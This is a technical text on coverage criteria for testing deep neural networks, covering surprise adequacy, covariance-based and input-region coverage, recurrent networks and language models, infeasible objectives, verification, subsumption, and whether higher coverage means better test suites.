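The intervals come from an earlier criterion. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) argue in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* that a suite should range from inputs that resemble the training data to inputs that differ greatly from it. They compare inputs by their *activation traces*, the lists of neuron values each input produces, usually in one layer. A trace contains more information than an activation pattern, which records only signs.

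They propose two scores for how surprising an input is. The likelihood-based score estimates how densely the training traces lie around the new trace, by placing a small bell curve on each training trace and averaging, and takes the negative logarithm of this density. The distance-based score applies only to classifiers. Let $x_a$ be the training input nearest to x, in terms of traces, among those with the same predicted class, and let $x_b$ be the training input nearest to $x_a$ in any other class. With α(x) for the trace of x, the score is

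$$\text{DSA}(x) = \frac{\|\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_a)\|}{\|\alpha(x_a) - \alpha(x_b)\|}$$

Suppose x1 to x5 are the training data, and the network assigns label A to x1 and x2 and label B to the others. The new input (0.1, 0.9), with predicted label A, has the outputs (3.4, 0, 5.9) in layer 3. The nearest training input with label A is x1, at a Euclidean distance of 2.14. From x1, the nearest input with label B is x5, at 8.35. The score is 2.14/8.35, or 0.26. The table also gives the scores for layer 2 and for the input (1, 0.5), with predicted label B.

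| Test | Score from layer 2 | Score from layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| (1, 0.5) | 3.58 | 1.72 |

*Surprise coverage* divides the range of scores from 0 to an upper bound U into n equal intervals. Each interval is an objective, which an input satisfies if its score lies in that interval. With U = 2 and n = 10, the two tests cover two intervals in layer 3, so the coverage degree is 20%. In layer 2 they cover only one, because the other test's score of 3.58 is above U. Raising U to 20 puts both layer 3 scores in the first interval and lowers the degree there to 10%.

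Without an upper bound on surprise, the list of objectives would be infinite, because an input can be arbitrarily surprising. Kim and colleagues compare the bound to the limit that testers set on the length of paths in a program. They add that extremely surprising inputs may be irrelevant, like a traffic sign given to a classifier of animal photographs. But they give no rule for where relevance ends, and they chose the bounds in their experiments by hand. For the likelihood-based score, they used 2,000 for a digit classifier, 100 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and 150 and 5 for two networks that steer cars. They divided each range into 1,000 intervals, so the interval width varied from 0.005 to 2 and coverage percentages from different networks have no common scale.

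The lower end also excludes some inputs. A training input has a distance-based score of 0 because it is its own nearest neighbour, and no interval contains 0. The likelihood-based score can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.

Each input has one score and falls in at most one interval, so covering 1,000 intervals requires at least 1,000 tests. The criterion otherwise fits the general definition of coverage, and the four properties of the coverage degree hold. On the digit classifier, the 10,000 MNIST test images reached 46.0% coverage with the distance-based score. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples from five attacks raised this to 72.3%, while neuron coverage rose only from 42.7% to 45.5%.

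Adversarial examples can score higher than ordinary inputs in one layer and lower in another. Kim and colleagues used the likelihood-based score to separate ordinary digits from adversarial examples and measured the result by ROC-AUC, the chance that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random ordinary image. For one attack, the ROC-AUC was 99.6% in an early layer and 38.0% in the last hidden layer, where the adversarial examples were mostly less surprising than ordinary digits.

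*A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) proposes computing the distance-based score from a sample of the training data, because comparing each test with every training input takes too long for large training sets. The paper also reports that the scores can change considerably when developers retrain the same network, since training involves random choices. The same suite may therefore have different coverage degrees on two networks that have the same layers and training data and similar accuracy.

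*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* removes the upper bound U in its experiments, fixes the interval width, and reports how many intervals the suite reached. The tester no longer has to choose U but must still choose the width, and the result is a count with no denominator.

### Scores without a list of objectives

The criterion that *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* itself proposes, *neural coverage*, has no intervals either. It measures how widely the values of each layer spread and how strongly they vary together. For two neurons i and j of a layer, the covariance is the average product of their deviations from their means over the test suite. For i = j it is the variance. Neural coverage adds up the absolute values of all covariances in a layer with m neurons, divides by m², and sums over the layers:

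$$\text{NLC} = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |\text{cov}_l(i, j)|$$

The argument for this measure is that neurons in a layer work together, so a criterion should consider their joint distribution. Multisection coverage loses this information because it divides each neuron's range into sections separately. Suppose two neurons have the values (0, 0) and (1, 1) on one suite and (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0) on another. Multisection coverage is the same for both suites because each neuron takes only the values 0 and 1, but the covariance is 0.25 on the first and 0 on the second. However, the more varied second suite scores lower on this measure, 0.125 instead of 0.25, because a strong correlation counts as coverage. The measure also takes absolute values, which hides the direction of a correlation, so a suite with only (0, 1) and (1, 0) also scores 0.25.

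Neural coverage is not a coverage degree in the sense defined earlier, because it has no objective set $\mathcal{R}$ and no value that represents full coverage. For the example network, the suite {x1, x2} scores about 6.7, of which 6.25 comes from layer 3, where the values are larger. On a text classifier, film reviews from the test data raised the score by 1,279.81 over the value for the training data. Rescaling the score to between 0 and 1, for example with s/(1 + s), would satisfy the broader definition of adequacy by Zhu and colleagues, but the result would still not be the fraction of a set of objectives that the suite covers.

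The score can also depend on the order of the tests. A new test whose output is near the average lowers the variance, so the paper's method updates the score only when it would increase. Suppose one neuron outputs 0, 10 and 5 on three tests. The variance is 25 after the second test, and the third would lower it to 16.7, so the score stays at 25. In the order 0, 5, 10, the variance rises to 6.25 and then to 16.7. The same suite can therefore get two scores, so the score is not a function of the test set alone. The score also violates diminishing returns, since the test with output 10 adds nothing to an empty suite but adds 25 to a suite that contains only the test with output 0.

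Rescaling a neuron affects the score more than it affects thresholds. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, as in the earlier change, multiplies the neuron's variance by 4. Larger factors can make a suite's score arbitrarily high, provided some hidden neuron's output varies across the suite.

The same paper describes a cluster-based criterion that lies between the two kinds. It counts groups of layer outputs and adds a new group when an output is farther than a threshold from the existing ones. If each group keeps its first output as its centre, the count also depends on the order of the outputs. With a threshold of 1, the outputs 0, 0.8 and 1.6 form two groups in this order, but only one if 0.8 comes first. These measures can still guide a search for new inputs, since a generator only has to check whether an input increased the score. But without a fixed list,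 the tester cannot tell which objectives are still uncovered.

### Regions of the input space

A tester can also define objectives without looking inside the network. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) argue in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* that criteria on internal structure are less likely to be directly useful, because nobody can enforce what an individual neuron means. Their projection coverage takes its objectives from operating conditions that experts list. Each test case is a single image with a record of these conditions.

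Covering every combination is impractical. Twenty conditions with three values each have 3²⁰ combinations, about 3.5 billion. Cheng and colleagues therefore consider only k conditions at a time. *2-projection* requires all nine combinations of values for each of the 190 pairs of conditions, which makes 1,710 objectives. For k = 3 there are 1,140 · 27 = 30,780 objectives (the paper gives 10,260, apparently from multiplying by 9 instead of 27).

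Small values of k require few pictures. Every picture has a value for every condition, so three pictures can be enough for full 1-projection coverage of any number of three-valued conditions. Full 2-projection coverage needs at least nine. Finding the smallest sufficient set is easy for k = 1 but NP-complete for k = 3.

The tester normally combines several conditions by multiplying their weights. The paper's example has six data points and three conditions, each with three values of weight 2. Three points share one combination of values, two share a second, and the last has a third. No two of these combinations have a value in common.

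| Conditions considered together | Points that count | Points required | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 18 | 83% |
| 2 | 18 | 108 | 17% |
| 3 | 6 | 216 | 3% |

In the first row, each condition has three values that require two points each, and the data supply 3, 2 and 1. The surplus point does not count, which leaves 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 out of 6 per condition. (The last row applies the same rule to all three conditions.)

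The formula thus gives partial credit, which preserves diminishing returns. It departs slightly from the general definition because no single test case can satisfy a requirement of two or more points.

Experts can also state rules that exclude impossible combinations, such as snow on the road inside a tunnel. In one of the paper's examples, a rule reduces 27 combinations to 21, which raises the coverage of the same data from 3/27 to 3/21. Such rules remove infeasible objectives from the denominator before testing begins, which is hard to do for activation patterns. Coverage includes only the conditions the experts list, so if they omit low sun, a suite can reach full coverage without any pictures taken against it.

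In the definition by Cheng and colleagues, a condition is any function that assigns one of finitely many values to a data point, so the categories can come from the *latent space* of a generative model as well as from experts. A variational autoencoder, for example, compresses each image into a short list of numbers. A tester can divide each number's range into intervals and treat each number as a condition. Ten numbers with five intervals each give 5¹⁰ combinations, almost ten million, but only 45 · 25 = 1,125 objectives for k = 2.

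The same model can help fill gaps, because its decoder turns any point of an open cell into an image. The tester should then check that the image is valid and that the encoder maps it back to the intended cell. The encoder also maps random noise to a point in the latent space, so the degree needs a separate validity check. The objectives are harder to explain than the experts' conditions, since an interval of the fourth number may not correspond to any property a person would recognise. The objectives also change whenever developers retrain the autoencoder, even if the network under test stays the same.

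### Recurrent networks

All the objectives so far assume that each neuron has one value per input. A *recurrent* network processes a sequence one element at a time and passes the values of its hidden layer on to the next step, so a neuron has one value for each element. Kim and colleagues suggest unrolling such a network up to a fixed number of steps and treating each step as a separate layer.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* does this for an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, that classifies film reviews. The paper lists 129 layers and 32,769 neurons, which fits 128 steps of 256 values each, plus one output neuron. The network uses the same weights at every step, so the 128 copies of a neuron resemble the split neurons discussed earlier, except that they receive different words. Inserting one word at the beginning of a review moves every later word to the next copy and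 can change which objectives the review satisfies.

The tester can avoid the copies by making the time step part of the covering relation. Let $h_{n,i}[x]$ be the value of neuron n after step i on the sequence x. The neuron could count as covered if it is active at some step or if it is active at every step:

$$\exists i.\ h_{n,i}[x] > 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \forall i.\ h_{n,i}[x] > 0$$

For example, suppose a neuron's value starts at 0. At each step, the neuron adds the next element of the sequence to its value and replaces any negative result with 0. Its values are 1, 0 and 1 on the sequence (1, −2, 1), and 0 and 1 on (−1, 1).

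| Objective | Number for 256 neurons and 128 steps | (1, −2, 1) | (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active at a given step | 32,768 | satisfies steps 1 and 3 | satisfies step 2 |
| Active at some step | 256 | satisfied | satisfied |
| Active at every step | 256 | not satisfied | not satisfied |

Lengthening a sequence can only make an objective easier to satisfy under the "some step" rule and harder under the "every step" rule. Adding test sequences to the suite never lowers the coverage degree under either rule, because one satisfying sequence is enough to meet an objective. The tester can also write objectives about change over time, such as a neuron switching from inactive to active between consecutive steps. Such an objective compares two values within one test case, whereas sign-sign coverage compares two separate inputs.

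### Language models

A language model reads a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and continues it one token at a time. *LeCov* (2024) proposes three types of coverage criteria for such models, concerning attention, neurons and uncertainty, and uses them to prioritize tests and guide test generation.

Longer sequences produce more attention weights, neuron values and uncertainty values. Attention weights describe how strongly the model draws on each token when it processes the current one. In a model that uses only the current and earlier tokens, one set of attention weights has n(n + 1)/2 entries for n tokens, or 5,050 for 100 tokens and 500,500 for 1,000. A criterion with a fixed set of objectives therefore has to summarise the weights instead of listing them. Each token also has its own neuron values, as in a recurrent network, and its own value for the model's uncertainty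 about the next token.

Under the rule "active at some token", longer inputs tend to get higher coverage. Suppose a neuron is active on 1% of tokens, independently of one another. A text of 100 tokens activates it with a probability of 63%, and a text of 1,000 tokens almost certainly does. Real tokens are not independent, but longer texts still tend to activate more neurons. Joining 50 short prompts into one long prompt could therefore produce a suite with high coverage from a single test case. Comparisons between suites should hold the total number of tokens fixed as well as the number of tests.

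Some researchers describe a model's internal state by *learned features* instead of neurons. A second network, trained on the model's neuron values, represents them as combinations of a few features from a large list. A tester could define an objective for each feature, satisfied when the feature is active on some token. If the features correspond to recognisable topics, the tester could use an open objective to guess what kind of text to try next, which is rarely possible with objectives for neurons. The second network's developers choose the number of features, so they would also determine the number of objectives. As with latent spaces, retraining that network would change the coverage degree even if the suite and the model stayed the same.

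At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. The neuron values on the reply therefore depend on which tokens were drawn, while those on the prompt depend only on the prompt. The definition of coverage assumes that cov(α, t) is either true or false for a test case t, so it matters whether t is the prompt alone or also includes the drawn tokens.

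If the test case is the prompt and the tester counts only activations on the prompt, coverage is well defined, but it ignores everything the model does while writing its reply. If the tester includes the reply, the same prompt can satisfy an objective on one run and miss it on the next. Suppose a neuron is active in 30% of the replies to a prompt. One reply covers it with probability 0.3, and at least one of ten replies covers it with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, about 97%. The coverage degree is then random and depends on the number of replies, and a larger suite can have lower coverage than a smaller one when the tester runs them separately. The tester could report an average over many runs, or redefine the objective so that a prompt satisfies it only if the neuron is active in, for example, at least half of the replies. The second option requires estimating the activation probability for every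 objective.

Including the random seed in the test case, along with the prompt, fixes the random draws. The test case also needs the sampling settings and the software version, because the same seed can lead to different tokens in another program. Even small rounding differences between machines can change one token, which can then change the rest of the reply.

The whole transcript, prompt and reply together, is a more stable choice. Given the tokens, the model's neuron values are fixed apart from rounding, and anyone with access to the model can recompute them without sampling. The covering relation is again true or false, and the suite is a finite set of token sequences. Transcripts also suit conversations, where the user's second message may depend on the model's first reply, so a list of prompts written in advance would not fit. However, a tester could write a reply that the model would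 almost never produce and count the activations it causes. To prevent this, the suite should contain only transcripts whose replies the model generated, and the tester should record the prompt, seed and settings used to produce them.

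## Full coverage: whether it can be reached and what it implies

Whether tests are single inputs, pairs or transcripts, a tester who finds a coverage degree below 1 must ask the same question as for the unexecuted branches discussed earlier, namely whether the suite lacks a suitable test or no such test exists. If none exists, further search is wasted effort.

### Infeasible objectives

In programs, an infeasible objective often comes from conditions that exclude each other. Anderson (2011), in *Data Flow Coverage 2*, gives this example:

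```
if (a < 0)  a = 0;
if (a > 10) a = 10;
```

The two if-statements give four paths, but only three can be executed. The first line turns a negative value into 0, which is not greater than 10, so no input makes both conditions true. Path coverage therefore cannot exceed 3/4, although the inputs −1 and 11 together execute every statement. Frankl and Weyuker mention a loop that always runs exactly five times. Its flow graph contains a path for every number of repetitions, and all but one of them are infeasible.

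Neuron coverage has an infeasible objective if some neuron is inactive on every input. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) calls a neuron *stably inactive* if its value before activation is zero or less on every valid input, and *stably active* if that value is zero or more on every valid input. The definition is limited to valid inputs because some inputs may never occur in practice.

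Following Huang and colleagues, we require both coordinates of an input (a, b) to the example network to lie between 0 and 1. The value of $n_{2,2}$ is then −2b, which is never positive, so the neuron is stably inactive. If only positive values count as active, its objective is infeasible. Under the sign rule of Sun and colleagues, the input (1, 0) satisfies the objective because the value is exactly 0, but the neuron still outputs 0. A stably inactive neuron is like dead code, which a developer would rather delete than test. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a method for removing such neurons without changing the network's outputs.

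Sign-sign (SS) coverage has more infeasible objectives on the unit square, because it requires both neurons of a pair to change sign. The neurons $n_{2,1}$ and $n_{3,1}$ are stably active there, so the five pairs that contain either of them are infeasible. The inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.1, 0.1) and (1, 0.5) satisfy the other four. The highest possible SS coverage is therefore 4/9, but nine inputs reach 9/9 if the coordinates can be any real numbers.

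Frankl and Weyuker describe the same effect in programs. Suppose a procedure prints the first n characters of a text, and the rest of the program only calls it with a positive n. The path that skips the printing loop is then infeasible in this program, though it might be feasible in another. They attach an *input constraint* to the procedure and call a path executable relative to that constraint. Developers who reuse the procedure have to check whether the constraint still holds, and the same precaution applies when developers change the scale of a network's inputs.

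### Counting only feasible objectives

Frankl and Weyuker address this by removing infeasible objectives. For each criterion C in their family, they define a criterion C\* that requires only what some execution can achieve, so every program has a test set that is adequate for C\*. With the same change, SS coverage on the unit square has four objectives, and the four inputs above reach 4/4.

The remedy requires defining feasibility precisely. If inputs may be any pair of real numbers, six of the eight conceivable sign patterns in layer 2 of the example network each fill a cone, as shown earlier. The pattern + + + occurs only at the origin, and − − − never occurs. The suite {x1, x2, x5, x6, x7, x9} has one input inside each of the six cones.

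| Patterns counted | Degree of the suite |
|---|---|
| All conceivable patterns | 6/8 (75%) |
| Patterns that occur on some input | 6/7 (86%) |
| Patterns that fill a region | 6/6 (100%) |

Applied strictly, Frankl and Weyuker's remedy gives a coverage of 6/7, and adding (0, 0) to the suite raises it to 7/7. Leaving out the pattern at the origin is a further decision, which is reasonable if the tester cares about inputs that could occur by chance, since a randomly drawn input would almost never be the origin.

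For programs, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an adequate test set exists under the original criteria. Under the new criteria, one always exists, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether a given set is adequate, because that would require knowing which of the uncovered objectives are infeasible. For ReLU networks, an algorithm can always decide whether an objective is feasible, but it may take far too long.

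### The cost of deciding feasibility

Checking a given suite takes only polynomial time. The tester runs the network on every input and compares neuron values, and for objectives that need two inputs, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the suite's size. As mentioned earlier, deciding whether any suite satisfies a formula is NP-complete. Sun and colleagues give no proof of this in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, but a closely related problem shows why it holds.

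Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, ask whether a network has an input that satisfies given linear inequalities and produces an output that satisfies others. Deciding whether a neuron objective is feasible is a problem of this kind. For example, we can ask whether $n_{3,3}$ can be active by cutting the network off after layer 3, treating $u_{3,3}$ as the output and requiring it to be at least 0.

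The problem is in NP because one can guess an activation pattern and check it in polynomial time. Once the sign of every earlier neuron is fixed, all values are linear functions of the input, and a linear program can find a suitable input or show that the pattern has none. In an earlier proof, Katz and colleagues guessed the input itself. Sälzer and Lange object that this proof gives no bound on how many digits the input might need, and derive such a bound from the linear program.

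Unless it guesses correctly, a simple algorithm has to try the patterns one by one. For $n_{3,3}$ there are 2³ = 8 patterns. For a neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier with layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, there are 2⁸⁹ (about 6 · 10²⁶). Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound.

To show that the problem is hard in general, they encode logical formulas as networks. The following simplified version is ours, and it concerns the activation of a single neuron. Take a formula made of clauses such as "p or q or not r", all of which must be true. Deciding whether any choice of truth values achieves this is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, and give the first hidden layer these neurons:

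- For each variable p, one neuron with output max(0, ½ − p) and one with output max(0, p − ½). Their sum is at most ½, and it equals ½ only if p is 0 or 1.
- For each clause, one neuron that outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. For "p or q or not r" the output is max(0, r − p − q).

A neuron in the second hidden layer adds the outputs for the variables, subtracts the outputs for the clauses, and has the bias −v/2, where v is the number of variables. Its value before activation is at most 0, and it equals 0 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. With the single clause above, the input (1, 0, 0) gives 0, while (0, 0, 1) makes the clause false and gives −1. A neuron with the value 0 counts as active, so some input activates this neuron if and only if the formula can be true. (If only positive values count as active, raising the bias by 0.1 has the same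 effect.) A fast method for deciding whether a neuron can be active would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

Determining whether a neuron can be covered becomes difficult from the second hidden layer onward. In the first hidden layer, the tester can maximise a neuron's value by setting each input coordinate to its highest value if its weight is positive and to its lowest if the weight is negative. A single evaluation then shows whether the neuron can be covered.

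### How DeepConcolic searches for a test

DeepConcolic starts from an existing test and looks for a new one nearby, instead of trying every pattern.

1. Remove all objectives that the current suite satisfies.
2. Among the open objectives and the existing tests, choose the pair in which the test comes closest to satisfying the objective.
3. Fix the signs of all neurons in the layers before the chosen neuron as they are on that test, and require the chosen neuron to be active.
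4. Solve a linear program for the input that meets these conditions and is closest to the test.
5. Add the new input to the suite if it is valid, meaning close enough to an input with a known label. Otherwise try again, and record the objective as failed when the search exceeds its cost limit.

For example, let the suite be {x1} with x1 = (0, 1). As computed earlier, the tool would choose $n_{3,2}$, which has the value −2. Layer 2 has the signs + − + on x1, and with these signs $u_{3,2}$ is 17a − 2b. The linear program is

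$$\begin{aligned} \text{minimise } d \text{ such that}\quad & |a| \le d,\quad |b - 1| \le d,\\ & 4a + b \ge 0,\quad -2b < 0,\quad b - a \ge 0,\quad 17a - 2b \ge 0 \end{aligned}$$

The solution is a = 2/19 and b = 17/19, about (0.105, 0.895), at a distance of 0.105 from x1. At this point $u_{3,2}$ is exactly 0, so the neuron is only just active. The linear program uses the L∞ distance because it can be expressed with linear inequalities. For L0, the number of changed pixels, DeepConcolic uses a different optimisation method.

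The remaining objective is $n_{2,2}$, which is active only if b is 0 or less. Every input that activates it is at least 1 away from x1. If x1 is the only input with a known label and the bound for validity is 0.3, the tool will reject every candidate and record a failure. No valid input can then satisfy the objective, although x2 and x3 satisfy it in the full input space.

A search can also fail when there are valid inputs that would succeed. Suppose the tool starts from x2 = (0, −1) and tries to activate $n_{3,1}$. On x2, layer 2 has the signs − + −, so only $n_{2,2}$ passes on a value, and its weight into $n_{3,1}$ is −7. With these signs $n_{3,1}$ is always negative, so the linear program has no solution. But $n_{3,1}$ has the value 3 on x1, where layer 2 has different signs. Sun and colleagues claim in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that linear programming returns a suitable pair of inputs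 whenever one exists, but this is true only for the signs that the program fixes.

The reported results also show that a test objective can be feasible even when a search fails to meet it. On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepConcolic reached an average neuron coverage of 84.98% with L∞ and 98.63% with L0, so the L∞ search missed at least 13% of the neurons even though some input could activate them. Part of this gap may come from the validity rule, since its bounds for the two distances admit different images.

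### What network verifiers can settle

To prove an objective infeasible, the tester needs a method that accounts for all activation patterns. One such method is mixed-integer linear programming, which adds to a linear program some variables that must be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange show how to write a ReLU neuron in this form. Let u and v be its values before and after activation and M a number larger than |u| can ever be:

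$$v - s = u, \qquad 0 \le v \le M(1 - z), \qquad 0 \le s \le Mz, \qquad z \in \{0, 1\}$$

If z = 0, then s = 0 and v = u, so the neuron is active. If z = 1, then v = 0 and u = −s, so the neuron is inactive or exactly at 0. Maximising u shows whether the neuron can be active, provided the inputs are bounded so that a suitable M exists. However, according to *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, solving such a problem for every neuron, even approximately, is impractical for large networks.

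Rough bounds take much less computation and are sometimes sufficient. On the unit square, the layer 2 output of $n_{2,1}$ lies between 0 and 5, that of $n_{2,2}$ is always 0, and that of $n_{2,3}$ lies between 0 and 1. Since $u_{3,1}$ is twice the output of $n_{2,1}$ plus that of $n_{2,3}$, it lies between 0 and 11, so $n_{3,1}$ is always active. These bounds are enough to prove all five infeasible SS objectives infeasible. For $u_{3,2}$, the same method gives a range from −5 to 15, so a tester could not rule out a value of −4, although the lowest value that occurs is −2. The lower bound is too low because the method combines the smallest output of $n_{2,1}$ with the largest output of $n_{2,3}$, as if the two could vary independently.

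Modern verifiers refine such bounds by splitting the problem into cases. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) compared seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics processor to compute bounds and, where they are too loose, handles a neuron's active and inactive cases separately. A verifier receives a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs, then finds an input that meets the condition, proves that none exists, or stops without an answer. A neuron objective fits this format directly, but an SS objective needs two copies of the network side by side, one for each input.

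The networks in the competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size alone is a poor guide to whether such tools could determine if coverage objectives are feasible. Many of the image problems are about whether a small change to one picture can change its label, and most neurons have a fixed sign over such a narrow range of inputs. Determining feasibility means considering every valid picture. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and 300 neurons, are closer to this situation because their properties cover wider ranges. The original attempts to verify them took between seconds and days, and some never finished; the competition allowed 116 seconds per problem.

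Total time also grows with the number of objectives. With a limit of 100 seconds each, the digit classifier's 152 neuron objectives would take up to about four hours and its 2,860 SS objectives up to about three days, and many might still be undecided at the end.

A tester can check a verdict of "feasible" by running the input that comes with it, but a verdict of "infeasible" is only as reliable as the tool. Kaulen and colleagues describe two sets of problems made to catch faulty tools. One encodes 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, much like the construction above. In the other, every problem has a solution that is hard to find, so a tool that reports none probably has a bug. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. A false proof of infeasibility would remove a feasible objective from the denominator and raise the coverage degree.

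It therefore helps to report undecided objectives separately. Suppose a suite satisfies 80 of 100 objectives, a verifier proves 15 infeasible, and 5 remain undecided. The degree over feasible objectives is then at least 80/85 (94%), and it is 100% if the last five are infeasible too. The failures that DeepConcolic records count as undecided.

### Subsumption

Full coverage under one criterion sometimes guarantees full coverage under another. Anderson gives the usual definition: criterion A *subsumes* criterion B if, for every program, every test set that satisfies A also satisfies B. For example, branch coverage, which requires tests to exercise both outcomes of every decision, subsumes statement coverage.

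Sun and colleagues define the relation from the other side. They call a criterion M₁ *weaker* than M₂ if, for every suite $\mathcal{T}$ on a network $\mathcal{N}$,

$$M_1(\mathcal{N}, \mathcal{T}) < 1 \ \Rightarrow\ M_2(\mathcal{N}, \mathcal{T}) < 1$$

A statement of the form "if P then Q" is equivalent to "if not Q then not P". A degree never exceeds 1, so "not below 1" means "equal to 1", and the definition becomes

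$$M_2(\mathcal{N}, \mathcal{T}) = 1 \ \Rightarrow\ M_1(\mathcal{N}, \mathcal{T}) = 1$$

M₂ then subsumes M₁ in the usual sense, with networks in place of programs. Under this definition, every criterion is "weaker" than itself.

SS coverage subsumes neuron coverage on any network with at least two hidden layers. Suppose a suite satisfies every SS objective for pairs of hidden neurons, and let n be any hidden neuron. At least one layer adjacent to n's is also hidden, so n belongs to some pair. The suite contains two inputs that satisfy this pair's objective. The sign of n differs between them, so it is +1 on one of them, and n is active on that input. Since this holds for every hidden neuron, neuron coverage is 1.

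In their proof, Sun and colleagues consider each neuron only as the later member of a pair. For layer 2, the proof therefore relies on pairs that begin with an input neuron, but input neurons cannot change sign when inputs lie between 0 and 1. Using layer 2 neurons as the earlier members of pairs avoids this problem.

The converse is false, since the suite {x1, x2} has full neuron coverage but an SS coverage of 0/9. Below full coverage, subsumption does not determine which of two suites ranks higher. For example, {x2, x3} has lower neuron coverage (5/6) than {x1, x2} but higher SS coverage (2/9).

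The proof does give some information about SS coverage just below 100%. A neuron that is never active leaves all its pairs uncovered. In the example network, each hidden neuron belongs to three of the nine pairs, so SS coverage of 7/9 or more implies full neuron coverage. In the digit classifier, with 67, 22 and 63 hidden neurons, every neuron belongs to at least 22 pairs. The reported SS coverage of 99.7% leaves only about nine of the 2,860 pairs uncovered, so every neuron must have been active at least once. This argument relies on the structure of the two criteria as well as the definition of subsumption.

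Subsumption has no practical meaning when the stronger criterion can never reach 1. On the unit square, SS coverage of the example network is at most 4/9. The condition "if SS coverage is 1" is therefore never true, so on this network SS coverage subsumes every criterion, including one that requires all 64 conceivable activation patterns. The definition covers all networks, so this one case does not determine whether SS coverage subsumes a given criterion in general. But if the SS objectives include pairs that begin with a pixel, as they do in Sun and colleagues' definition, full coverage is impossible for every image classifier with pixel values between 0 and 1. Their lemma then holds vacuously for all of these classifiers and provides no information about their neuron coverage.

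When some SS objectives are infeasible, a suite can reach full safety coverage without full SS coverage, even though Sun and colleagues rank SS coverage as weaker. Safety coverage requires one test for every activation pattern that occurs. On the unit square, six patterns occur, and the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.5), (0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.5) and (0, 1) produce all of them. Safety coverage is then 6/6, but SS coverage is still 4/9. The ranking holds if SS coverage counts only feasible pairs, because whenever two inputs satisfy an SS objective, a suite with every pattern contains two inputs with the same signs as those two, and they also satisfy it.

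However, removing infeasible objectives does not preserve every relation. Frankl and Weyuker found this for programs, using a criterion called all-du-paths, which requires tests to follow every route without repeated loops from where a variable receives a value to each place that uses it. This criterion ordinarily subsumes statement coverage. In one of their examples, the program always goes through a loop more than once before it reaches certain statements, so the routes without repeated loops are infeasible. Once these routes are removed, a suite can satisfy the criterion without executing a statement that another input would reach.

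A test suite can also reach full SS coverage over feasible pairs without reaching full neuron coverage. Suppose a network has one input a, which may be any real number. Its first hidden layer has a neuron A with the value a before activation and two identical neurons B and B′ with the value −a − 1. The second hidden layer has one neuron C, whose value before activation is the output of A minus 1. B and B′ always change sign together, so the pairs (B, C) and (B′, C) are infeasible and only (A, C) remains. The inputs −0.5 and 2 satisfy it, because A and C are inactive on −0.5 and active on 2 while B and B′ are inactive on both. SS coverage over feasible pairs is therefore 1/1, but neuron coverage is only 2/4. The input −2 would activate B and B′, so a tester who removes infeasible SS objectives should measure neuron coverage separately.

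## Whether a higher coverage degree means a better test suite

Subsumption ranks criteria by what their objectives require, not by the faults that test suites reveal. Yet testers usually raise coverage because they expect to find more faults. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) says that tests covering more of a program's statements are more likely to find problems in its code, and applies the same idea to networks by basing coverage on neuron activity.

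*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl) uses a testable version of the claim that higher coverage means a better test suite. This version, the *strong coverage hypothesis*, states that a suite's coverage is at least moderately correlated with the faults it detects. If the hypothesis holds for a network, a suite with a higher coverage degree will usually reveal more of that network's faults than a suite with a lower one.

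The strong coverage hypothesis, which compares test suites for one network, is easy to confuse with two other claims. The first is that a coverage goal helps a search algorithm find failing inputs, which one can test by running the algorithm with and without the goal. The second compares different networks and says that a well-covered network is more robust, meaning that small changes to an input are less likely to change the label the network gives it.

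### Suite size and what counts as a fault

Adding tests to a suite never lowers its coverage under the usual criteria, and it never lowers the number of failures found. Larger suites therefore tend to have higher coverage and find more failures. Even a useless criterion, such as the number of different values the top left pixel takes, would appear to predict failures if the suites differed enough in size.

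*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) showed that this problem affects earlier experiments, including the one in which Ma and colleagues raised coverage by adding adversarial examples to a test set. Chen's team ran the missing control on ResNet-20, which classifies small colour images from CIFAR-10. With 5,000 ordinary images, 1,000-section coverage was 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%.

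The result also depends on what the researcher counts as a fault. The simplest measure is the number of misclassified inputs. Some studies count adversarial examples instead, though an input built to fool a network does not always succeed. Both measures can count one cause many times. For example, a suite with eight misread traffic signs, all covered in snow, has more failures but reveals fewer causes than a suite with three misread signs, one covered in snow, one seen at night and one behind a branch.

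A fourth measure is the *mutation score*. The tester makes many altered copies of the network, called *mutants*. A test *kills* a mutant if the mutant's output on that test differs from the original network's. The score is the fraction of mutants that the test suite kills. It has the form of a coverage degree in which each mutant is an objective.

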